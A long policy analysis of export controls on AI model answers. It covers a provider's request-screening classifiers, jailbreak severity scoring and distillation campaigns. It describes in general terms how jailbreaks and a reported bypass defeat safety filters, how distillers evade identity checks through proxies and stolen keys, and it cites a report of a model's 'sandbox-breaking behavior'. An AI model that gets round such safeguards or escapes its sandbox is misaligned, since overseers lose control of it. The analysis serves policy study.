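As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled two to one that the licensing rules for encryption source code were an unconstitutional prior restraint (a requirement to get official permission before speaking). The majority thought the rules gave officials too much discretion and applicants too little protection. Officials had to decide an application or refer it to the president within 90 days, but the president had no deadline, and applicants could not challenge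 a refusal in court.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course on computers and the law. Commerce had told him he could export a printed chapter containing the code without a license but needed one for the same code in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The judges sent the case back to the lower court without striking down the rules, and said that national security interests could outweigh the interest in speech. The EAR still distinguish between encryption code in a printed book and the same code in a file.

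Neither case settles the law on AI answers. The appeals court withdrew the *Bernstein* opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and it never issued a new ruling because the government relaxed the encryption rules in 2000. Bernstein and Junger also wanted to publish their material, whereas a model writes an answer for one customer, and no human chooses the words. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that its output was speech. Providers and users could reply that the First Amendment also protects people's right to receive information, whoever or whatever wrote it.

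The procedural problems that troubled the *Bernstein* judges would be at least as bad for AI answers. Commerce still has 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, and the Senate Banking Committee letter cites reports that the department has held some routine applications for longer. Congress has exempted most export decisions from ordinary judicial review. Waiting three months for a chatbot's answer amounts to being refused one, while the same delay is a nuisance for someone publishing a program.

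The government has better precedents if it keeps the rule narrow. In *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), the same San Francisco court heard the case of a company that had given missile-related manufacturing know-how to a French firm without a license. It held that the government could restrict such exports without violating the First Amendment, as long as the information related significantly and directly to specific weapons on the control list. An unpublished process for making a military-grade detector is much closer to that kind of information than to a student's encryption paper.

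But for information with both peaceful and military applications, the court also required that the exporter know, or have reason to know, that the recipient intended the prohibited use. If a court required the same for AI answers, prosecutors would have to show what the provider knew about an answer that perhaps none of its employees had read.

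## Fable 5's filters: what screening every request involves

To withhold controlled answers, a provider would need a system that checks every request automatically. Anthropic already runs one for Fable 5, built to prevent misuse rather than to comply with export law. It gives a fair idea of what a query-level control involves and how often such a control makes mistakes.

### From prompt to answer

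Classifiers check both what users ask Fable 5 and what it writes back. At launch, Anthropic set them to flag signs of distillation and requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Biology requests now go to the newer Opus 5.

Anthropic did not at first tell users that it had restricted Fable's help with developing advanced AI models. After protests, it apologized and made the restriction visible, according to Fortune (2026).

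For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, penetration testing (attacking a system to test its defenses) | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
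| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, studying past attacks | Allow |

Anthropic blocks some low-risk requests on purpose. No classifier separates harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly, so the company has to choose between blocking more harmless requests and letting more harmful ones through. It added what it calls a safety margin, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

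Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that staff spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's "constitution," its rules about what to allow. They asked experts for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and tested it. A provider that filtered for controlled technology might have to repeat much of this whenever BIS amended the control list.

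### Storing prompts for later review

Some misuse is visible only across many requests. In an espionage campaign, for example, each prompt may look ordinary. Anthropic therefore keeps all prompts and answers from Fable and Mythos for 30 days, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Automated systems scan them, and a small group of approved reviewers can read conversations that the systems flag. Anthropic logs every time a reviewer opens a conversation, and reviewers can't alter the log. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

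Consumers noticed no change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. But many businesses had arrangements under which Anthropic stored nothing, and these did not cover Fable. Banks and other regulated companies found this especially difficult.

In September, Anthropic offered businesses a compromise, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, that lets them keep the data in their own cloud accounts. Automated systems still scan the data, but the customer's staff review any flags. Anthropic planned to phase this in from the fall, and in the meantime it lets eligible customers use Fable without any retention. In August, OpenAI announced its own system, Private Safety Processing, which monitors use without retaining customers' prompts and answers, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

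These arrangements would fit export law badly. Many of BIS's rules depend on what the exporter knows, but the customer might learn of a suspicious pattern that the provider never sees. The EAR also generally require companies to keep export records for five years, so a provider that treated some answers as exports would have to store records of them for much longer than 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* called safety monitoring and potential government visibility "adjacent concepts." A legal duty to report flagged prompts would link the two more closely and reduce customers' privacy.

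### What the published figures measure

At launch, Anthropic said that its classifiers rerouted requests to Opus in less than 5 percent of sessions. That figure includes both harmful requests that the classifiers caught and harmless ones that they flagged by mistake, so it is not an error rate. The share of requests rerouted may have been much smaller, because a session can contain many requests.

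The classifier that Anthropic trained after the June order blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 percent of cases. This figure is for one known technique, and the classifier may do worse against methods it was not trained on. Anthropic admitted that false alarms rose but did not say by how much. The praise it reported from the Commerce Department's testers at CAISI does not show how large the rise was, because a filter can resist attacks very well and still block a lot of legitimate work.

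Harmless requests can easily trigger the filters. While researching Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, the author asked Fable for recent literature on jailbreaks and got an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. Developers complained about such interruptions, and the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that they were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

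Anthropic has since reduced the interruptions. In August it cut biology reroutings by about 85 percent. In September it told users of its coding tool to expect about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session (*Made with Fable 5.1*). Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that in early tests of Fable 5.2, released in November, cybersecurity blocks fell by about another 60 percent and biology blocks by about 40 percent. If both cybersecurity figures applied to the same users, about 16 interventions would remain for every 100 before September. This estimate is rough because the November tests covered more products.

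But part of September's improvement came from a policy change. Anthropic decided to let Fable look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them, so requests that used to trigger the filter no longer did. A company filtering for export law could not relax its rules this way, because BIS decides what is controlled. It could only make its classifier more accurate, which is harder.

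The filters also affect the model's performance. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9 percent. Anthropic said the filters probably lowered Fable's results, since a weaker model completed the tasks that triggered them. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* called such scores a "moving target" because Anthropic can adjust the filters at any time.

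Better classifiers won't stop every attack. Resilient Cyber cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every possible adversarial prompt. Other developers have the same problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, mention research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four advanced models. Developers therefore couldn't comply with a law that required their filters to catch every attack.

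### Why most flags would be wrong

Even a very accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider receives a million requests and 100 of them are harmful. Its filter catches 99 percent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones.

The filter flags 99 of the harmful requests and misses one. It also wrongly flags 1 percent of the 999,900 harmless requests, or 9,999. Of the 10,098 flags in total, about 0.98 percent are correct. In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

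Lowering the false-alarm rate helps a great deal, but it has to fall very far:

| False-alarm rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 99 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99 | about 100 | 50% |

The provider could also run a slower, more careful check on flagged requests. If this cleared 99 percent of the wrong flags and kept 99 percent of the correct ones, about 100 wrong flags and 98 correct ones would remain. That is probably optimistic, because the harmless requests that reach the second check are the ones that look most like harmful ones.

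Anthropic can tolerate many false alarms because each one costs little. The user gets an answer from Opus, which is annoying but usually still useful. The costs would be much higher if each flag triggered a legal duty:

- If the provider had to apply for a license, three million requests would generate about 30,300 applications, roughly as many as BIS processed in all of 2025.
- If a specialist had to spend five minutes reviewing each flag, a million requests would require about 840 hours of work.
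- If the provider had to report each flag to the government, officials would receive about 100 harmless prompts for every harmful one.

The provider could still be fined for the request it missed if the answer contained controlled technology and the user needed a license. A company that can be fined for misses but not for false alarms has a reason to widen its safety margin, and users would then lose even more lawful answers.

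### Content is only part of the question

Fable's filters judge what a request or answer contains, whereas export law also asks about the recipient, the destination and sometimes the end use. As a result, the filters would block much that export law permits and allow some things that it restricts:

| Request | Fable 5's filters | Export law |
|---|---|---|
| A US citizen in Ohio asks for a working exploit | Flag it | No license needed |
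| A Canadian on a work visa in Boston asks for an unpublished method of casting turbine blades | Outside the areas they cover | No license needed |
| A Chinese citizen on a work visa in Boston asks for the same method | Outside the areas they cover | License needed |

A provider could train another classifier to recognize turbine know-how, although even experts find it hard to classify an answer under the EAR. But if the two engineers in Boston sent identical prompts, no classifier could tell them apart. One of them could write that she is Canadian, but the filter could not verify this.

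Anthropic has a similar difficulty with its own rules. It says a legitimate penetration test differs from an attack in who is doing the work and with what authorization. It can't reliably determine this from a prompt, so it expects to block such requests until it can better limit access to "known good actors."

Rerouting would not satisfy export law either. Anthropic sends flagged requests to Opus, a weaker model, because it is less likely to give an attacker anything new. But an answer containing controlled technology is controlled whichever model writes it, so to comply with a rule about answers, the provider would have to filter Opus's answers too.

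The two systems also treat widely available information differently. Anthropic is more willing to let Fable find a flaw if other models can find it too, but the EAR does not exempt unpublished technology just because a rival's model could produce it.

### A severity scale for failed safeguards

Filters will sometimes fail, and in June 2026 the government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious one failure was. Anthropic wrote afterwards that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act." It began drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0, for informational findings, to CJS-4, for critical ones, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

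The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

Graders add up the scores to get a provisional level. They can raise it if they think the formula understates the danger, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop and assign CJS-0.

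Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. By this reasoning, Amazon's bypass would probably have scored very low, since weaker models could produce the same results. Officials were more worried about what the bypass might lead to, and the draft leaves that largely to the graders' discretion.

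The government could use the scale to decide when to direct a provider. It might, for example, give a company a deadline to fix a CJS-2 jailbreak and reserve the power to suspend a model for CJS-4. Companies would then know in advance roughly what could lead to an order, and nobody would need to classify individual answers. But if officials could raise a score at their discretion, they could do so to justify an order they already wanted to give.

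Resilient Cyber considers the criteria a solid start but warns against relying on a single score. The scale resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Federal agencies long used CVSS scores to decide how quickly to fix flaws, until the government's cybersecurity agency replaced that approach with one that gives context more weight. A CVSS score does not show whether attackers are exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed. The CJS draft has a similar gap, because the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot.

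Critics also object to companies grading their own failures. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but argue that developers have an incentive to understate the severity of jailbreaks, since they like to advertise how well their models withstand testing. The two propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports of jailbreaks, grade them by a common standard, and notify the affected companies and the government at the same time. Companies would have a limited period to fix the problem before the findings became public.

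## Checking who the customer is: identity rules and distillation

Before opening an account, a provider can try to find out whether the customer is Canadian or Chinese, which a filter can't determine from a prompt. This check is an account-level control. Commerce proposed identity checks for cloud companies in 2024, and AI companies have since introduced their own.

### The 2024 proposal for cloud companies

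Foreign hackers often rent servers from American companies, launch attacks from those servers and move on before investigators can identify them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule, would have made US cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. BIS based the rule on IEEPA, the sanctions statute, so the agency would not have had to show that renting out a server was an export.

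Each provider would have had to collect every customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and internet addresses, work out which customers were foreign, and verify the identities of those who were. If the customer was a company, the provider would also have had to verify any foreign individual who owned at least 25 percent of it or had substantial control over it. BIS would have let providers choose their own methods, provided they could form a "reasonable belief" about who each customer was. It decided against requiring national identification numbers because checking them would be too burdensome.

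The proposal was easier to apply than the June 2026 order because a provider only had to separate US persons from everyone else. Under President Trump's January 2021 order, the basis for the identity checks, anyone located in the United States is a US person. The Canadian engineer in Boston would therefore not have needed verification, even though she is a foreign person under the EAR.

Providers would also have had to keep verification records for two years after a customer last used or closed an account, and certify their procedures to Commerce every year. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to run equivalent checks. If a reseller failed to fix a known problem, the American provider would have had to end the relationship within 30 days.

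The proposal would also have required providers to report, within 15 days, any transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. In the report, the provider would have identified the customer and given the expected dates of the training run, the estimated number of operations and the security measures protecting the model's weights.

Commerce could also have barred accounts held by a particular foreigner, or by all customers in a country, after consulting other departments and issuing a written explanation. These bans would have expired after a year unless Commerce extended them. The June 2026 order had no such time limit, and its reasoning was in a private letter.

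The rule would probably not have applied to ordinary use of Claude or ChatGPT. It covered services that let customers run software "that is not predefined," but someone who queries a hosted model uses a program the provider chose. Commerce would have to change the definition to apply the same checks to AI companies' customers.

### Objections, and what happened to the proposal

Before writing the proposal, BIS asked the public for ideas and received 21 comments. Most commenters expected the checks to be a burden, and some thought skilled hackers would get around them. Others warned that foreign customers would move to foreign cloud companies. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology think tank ITIF, supported the government's goal but found "multiple deficiencies" that would make the proposed solutions ineffective.

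Commenters also raised European and Californian privacy law. To find its foreign customers, a provider would have to collect data about all its customers, including Americans. A foreign dissident who rented an American server to publish anonymously would have to reveal his identity to the provider. Stored identity documents are also a target for thieves. In 2025, hackers who broke into a contractor used by the chat service Discord may have obtained images of about 70,000 users' government IDs, many of which Discord had collected to check ages.

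BIS was willing to accept monitoring of customers' activity in place of identity checks. A provider could apply for an exemption if it ran a program to detect and respond to signs of abuse, such as suspicious activity on an account.

The proposal has not advanced. In April 2026, Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still listed no further action after the comment period closed on April 29, 2024. By then, Trump had revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI, the basis for the training reports and the duties concerning foreign resellers. Commerce could still finish the rest of the rule under Trump's 2021 order.

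### Renting computing power and shipping chips

One argument for checking cloud customers is that the government has little control over a chip once it has left the country. In a paper for BIS, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) compared shipped chips with rented computing power. The last column of the table below extends their comparison to hosted models.

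| What can the seller control? | Shipped chips | Rented computing power | Access to a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | First destination only | Yes, if it checks users | Yes, if it checks users |
| User | First buyer only | Possible with identity checks | The account holder, but often not the person typing |
| Use | No | Partly, from the amount of computing | Partly, from prompts and answers |
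| Changes after the sale | No | Can cut the customer off at any time | Can close the account but can't take back answers |

Heim and Egan concluded that the government should use this extra control selectively. They proposed identity checks only for customers using enough computing power to train a model with 10^26 operations, and restrictions only on specific organizations of concern. They argued that a general ban would push customers toward less regulated countries and encourage China to build its own capacity.

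The high threshold keeps their scheme cheap because few customers would reach it. They estimated that a training run of that size would cost at least $350 million on rented machines and that fewer than a dozen organizations trained models at that scale. Compliance costs far more for banks, which have to check all their customers. Financial companies in the United States and Canada spent an estimated $56.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022.

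The same threshold would miss most users of hosted models, including some who use them to build a rival. Suppose a foreign laboratory collects 151 million answers from an American model, each exchange takes 10,000 tokens (word fragments), and the model performs two trillion operations per token. The total is about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3 percent of Heim and Egan's threshold. The number of exchanges comes from a real case, but the other two figures are invented.

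They also expected that a customer could hide behind a shell company, so providers should ask who owns it. A customer could also split its work among several providers to stay below the threshold, which the providers could detect by comparing records using techniques that keep other customers' data private. Checking ownership has since become harder. Heim and Egan noted that companies would soon have to report their owners to the US Treasury, so they would have the information ready, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

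### What AI companies check

The major American AI companies publish lists of the countries where they offer their services, and none of the lists includes China. A provider can enforce its list fairly cheaply by checking a customer's internet address, phone number and payment card. These checks don't prove where someone is, since a user can route traffic through another country, but together they stop casual users.

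A Chinese company can pass a location check by opening an office in Singapore. In September 2025, Anthropic therefore barred organizations that are more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places it does not serve, wherever those organizations operate. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that this would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in sales. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 data-center rule also depends on where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters.

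An ownership test suits the government's concern about foreign laboratories better than a nationality test does. A Chinese laboratory's Delaware subsidiary is not a foreign person under the EAR, so a rule limited to foreign persons would not cover it. The same rule would cover a Chinese nurse working on a visa in a Boston hospital, where the risk is much harder to see. But which companies an ownership test covers depends on its threshold. Anthropic's majority test does not exclude a Singapore company that is 30 percent owned by a Chinese investor, whereas BIS's 2024 proposal would have required a cloud provider to identify that investor.

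Since April 2025, OpenAI has required organizations that want certain advanced models through its API to verify themselves with a government ID from a country it serves. One ID can verify only one organization every 90 days. These rules make it harder to open accounts in bulk, but they don't establish the nationality of everyone in the organization, because only one person has to show an ID.

Anthropic did not have citizenship or nationality data for most of its users when the June 2026 order arrived. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company later changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect this data, presumably in response to the order. The change allows Anthropic to ask users for the data but does not show that it has begun checking all of them.

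### Why nationality is hard to verify

Location and payment checks use information that a provider already receives. The provider has to ask customers for their nationality, and common documents often don't establish it. The Canadian engineer may have a Massachusetts driver's license, like her American colleagues. A Chinese passport shows that its holder is a Chinese citizen, but she is not a foreign person if she also has a green card. BIS looks at a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so someone with two passports may count as a national of either country.

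The answer can also change. Suppose Canada is a restricted destination for a controlled technology, and the engineer gets her green card in October. She needs a license for that technology in September but not in November, so a provider that checked her status only when she signed up would apply the wrong rule.

Business accounts are even harder to check. Greenberg Traurig points out that a customer's employees and contractors may reach a model without logging in to the AI company's website. A company's sales software might send their questions through an API, or a programming tool might switch automatically to the newest model. An AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps, might send hundreds of prompts overnight for a team in three countries, and even the company running it might struggle to say whose nationality counts.

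The provider could ask the employer to certify that only permitted people will use the model. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) asked Commerce for a similar arrangement, in which cloud providers could rely on customers' own certifications when deciding whether to report AI training. Certification makes sense for a large employer, which knows its staff far better than Anthropic does. It works less well for a software company with a million customers, which would have to ask them for the same certification. A certification would also give the provider little protection if the provider had evidence that the customer was lying, because BIS treats willful avoidance of facts as knowledge.

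### May a company ask?

US law generally lets a company ask about nationality, but treating people differently because of their answers can be illegal. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act bars businesses from discriminating against customers by citizenship or immigration status. It makes an exception for checking immigration status, and acting on the result, where federal law requires it. A federal statute, section 1981, gives everyone in the United States the same right to make contracts. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether it bars private companies from discriminating against noncitizens. In 1987, one ruled that the statute did not prevent a bank from refusing credit to a man because he was not a citizen.

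A provider that follows a binding order is therefore safer than one that excludes foreigners because officials quietly asked it to. Excluding only the people the order covers is also safer, because a company that rejected everyone with a Chinese passport would turn away green card holders, whom export law treats like citizens.

Employers have a similar problem with their own staff. In 2023, General Motors paid $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export compliance checks discriminated against some noncitizens, partly by requiring permanent residents to show foreign passports. A company that wants to give its staff access to a restricted model needs to find out which employees are foreign persons without asking any of them for more documents than the law requires.

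Privacy law adds duties about the data collected. California classes citizenship and immigration status as sensitive personal information. Companies have to tell people when they collect it, and people can limit some of its uses. For European users, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for processing personal data. A legal obligation counts as a basis only if it comes from EU or member-state law, so a provider following a US rule would need another legal basis.

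The information is also more revealing when a provider holds it together with someone's prompts. An immigrant might ask a chatbot about asylum, an illness or a dispute with an employer. If the same company has verified her nationality and visa status, a thief or an official who obtains its records learns much more than they would from anonymous questions.

### Millions of ordinary questions

Distillation is a good test of these controls because the companies have published figures on it, and because it has a victim who is motivated to look for it. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, the company accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude:

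| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding, tool use |

Anthropic gave an example of the kind of prompt it saw, which instructed Claude to act as an expert data analyst and base its insights on real data and complete reasoning. An accountant in Ohio could send the same prompt, and Claude's answer would almost certainly contain nothing on the control list. A rule that examined single answers would rightly allow this one, since it is harmless.

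Anthropic had evidence that is not visible in a single prompt. It became suspicious when variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. It also compared internet addresses, payment methods and timing, and traced some accounts to particular researchers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

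Much of it can't be seen in a single account either. Across the three campaigns, accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so its average must have been at least 3,400. A limit of 1,000 exchanges per account would have slowed Moonshot, but the other two could have stayed within it if they had spread their requests evenly, so the provider needs to compare accounts.

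The campaigns grew during 2026. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic named seven laboratories in September and linked 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. Сизов's *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (2026) reports that Anthropic counted almost 200 million exchanges across five campaigns, and that Alibaba's took place between May and July. OpenAI has reported similar activity by DeepSeek.

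The US government supports the main accusation. In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of targeting Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy for developing AI.

The published numbers don't fully support that last claim, because a count of exchanges measures how much data a laboratory collected, not how much its model improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also notes that the disclosures do not measure how important distillation is to China's AI sector as a whole. Anthropic has a commercial interest here and has long supported export controls. The three laboratories it named in February had not publicly responded when TechInformed reported the accusations. Still, Anthropic gave specific figures and explained how it identified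 the laboratories, so it seems likely that large campaigns took place, even if their effect remains uncertain.

### How distillers get past identity checks

Anthropic's evidence also shows that identity checks have limits. The company already barred customers in China and the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, but the laboratories still used Claude. Many bought access from proxy services, which open large numbers of accounts and resell access to them. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it.

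The laboratories had several other ways in:

- **Stolen credentials.** ClawBeat reports that distillers used stolen credit cards and API keys. An API key identifies a customer's software to the provider, so a thief who has one appears to be a customer who has already passed every check.
- **Shared subscriptions.** The three agencies describe companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.
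- **Intermediaries.** Some services that offer access to many models automatically hide information about the user. If the provider blocks one route, the distiller's software can switch to another.
- **Other people's conversations.** Some laboratories silently passed their own customers' requests to Claude, so the prompts came from real people with ordinary questions. Others bought transcripts of users' conversations from resellers, and for those they did not need an account at all.

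A stricter nationality check would do little about most of these. It would block the Canadian engineer who gives her real citizenship but let through a distiller using a stolen American account.

Identity checks can still make distillation more expensive. If every account required a different genuine ID, replacing 20,000 banned accounts would take 20,000 people willing to lend their names, or a lot of good forgeries. Anthropic seems to see some value in such checks, since it tightened verification for students, security researchers and startups after finding that distillers often posed as them. Requiring resellers to identify their own customers, as BIS proposed for cloud services, would also target distillers' main route to the models more directly than asking each user for a passport. But many of the proxies have no contract with the AI company and would ignore the requirement.

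Monitoring suits distillation better than identity checks do. Anthropic has built classifiers to detect distillation across many accounts, and it shares technical signs of the campaigns with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. The government could require similar monitoring, modeled on BIS's 2024 exemption, which allowed cloud companies to watch for abuse instead of verifying every foreigner. A provider would then have to look for suspicious patterns and act on them, but it would not have to decide whether any single answer was an export.

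## The remote access bill and the November 2026 data-center rule

The weakest part of Commerce's case in June 2026 was its claim that using a hosted model is an export. Two other 2026 measures do not depend on that claim. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January, would let Commerce regulate remote access to an item whether or not anyone exports it. BIS's November rule on overseas data centers relies on existing law and restricts advanced chips according to who will use them remotely.

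### What the House passed

Representative Mike Lawler introduced the bill in April 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0, and the House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still lists it. The law firm Baker McKenzie thought the bill was unlikely to get ordinary debate time in the Senate but said it could pass by unanimous consent, a faster procedure that a single senator can block. If the Senate doesn't act before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill's supporters will have to start over.

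The text, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), defines remote access by four main elements:

- A foreign person gets access to an item subject to US export jurisdiction.
- The access is through a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service.
- The person is somewhere other than where the item is.
- The Secretary of Commerce has determined that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

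The access must also be "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent." This requirement might protect a careful provider from civil fines, which BIS can currently impose without showing fault. But the phrase could instead describe the user's state of mind, in which case it would give providers little protection, because almost everyone who types a prompt does so on purpose.

The House bill lets the Secretary decide which risks are serious. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, gave colleagues some examples: surveillance that undermines human rights, access to tools for offensive cyber operations, and training AI models that could enable weapons of mass destruction or evade human oversight. He also said the bill was about people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but the text the House passed doesn't list any countries, so it also covers people from elsewhere, such as Canada.

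### Rented chips or prompts?

The bill's sponsors were mainly worried about Chinese companies renting American chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't obtain the chips themselves.

But the bill covers items, which include software and technology. Baker McKenzie expects it to cover software as a service, in which customers use a program on the seller's server, as well as rented computing power. A hosted model counts as software as a service if the model is an item. Even if it isn't, the chips that run it are items, and a lawyer could argue that every prompt uses them remotely. Baumgartner's example of access to hacking tools could also describe someone asking Mythos to write an exploit.

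The wording would therefore probably cover queries, including those of the Canadian engineer in Boston. She is a foreign person using a model in Virginia, and the bill does not require her to be abroad. Commerce would no longer have to show that the model revealed technology to her, which is the hardest part of any deemed-export case, and nobody would have to classify the answer she received.

Passing the bill would not restrict her immediately. The Secretary would first have to find a serious risk, and BIS would have to create a license requirement. Baker McKenzie infers from the need for a finding that some online services would be unaffected. Still, the standard is fairly low, since the Secretary only has to find that use of the item *could* pose a serious risk. The bill also leaves in place ECRA's exemption from most court review under the APA, so a company would struggle to challenge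 the finding.

The bill would make a future letter like the one to Anthropic easier to defend, because it extends to remote access the ECRA provision that lets Commerce tell individual companies they need a license. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed of planned regulations on remote access, but not of letters to individual companies, which are not regulations. The bill does not amend the emerging-technology power, Lutnick's second legal ground, so Commerce would still have to find an export, reexport or transfer before using that power.

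Wise (2026), in *House passes Remote Access Security Act to limit adversaries remote access*, advised providers to expect more verification and record-keeping for foreign users, particularly those who might have ties to China.

### What the bill implies about BIS's current powers

Lawler told the House that, under existing law, physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items." Representative Gabe Amo, who managed the debate for the Democrats, said more carefully that the laws "do not explicitly cover" it. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* refers to "what many perceive to be a gap" in BIS's authority.

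These statements are stronger evidence against Commerce than the existence of a bill, because the sponsor thought BIS lacked the power. A court would still give them limited weight, since Congress passed ECRA in 2018 and speeches by members of one chamber in 2026 are poor evidence of what Congress meant then.

BIS had already claimed some authority over remote access. Baker McKenzie notes that in 2025 BIS warned providers that they could need a license to give Chinese users access to advanced chips for training AI models if this might support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. BIS based the warning on the end-use controls in Part 744 of the EAR. The gap is therefore mostly in ordinary commercial access, where the provider has no sign of a military purpose. In November 2026, BIS filled part of that gap without waiting for the Senate.

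### Controlling access through the chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not appear to have written its own rule. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (the administration now calls AI "Super Intelligence"), BIS (2026) credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

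Sending advanced chips to a company headquartered in China already required a license, even if the chips were going to another country. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* traces this requirement to a rule that took effect in November 2023. Shipping advanced chips to a Shenzhen company's own data center in Dublin required a license, but the company could rent the same chips from an Irish operator without one. BIS described the new control, section 744.24 of the EAR, as "a logical extension" of the earlier requirement.

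A supplier that plans to ship 2,000 advanced chips to the Irish operator now needs a license if it knows the operator will give the Shenzhen company direct or indirect access to a "significant volume" of computing power. As elsewhere in the EAR, the supplier can't protect itself by not asking who the tenants are. BIS will decide applications case by case.

Suppose the Shenzhen company first approaches the operator a year after the chips arrive. Even though no chip moves, the new use counts as an in-country transfer, so the operator needs a license before serving the company above the threshold. BIS could therefore regulate remote use of the chips without declaring that remote access is itself an export.

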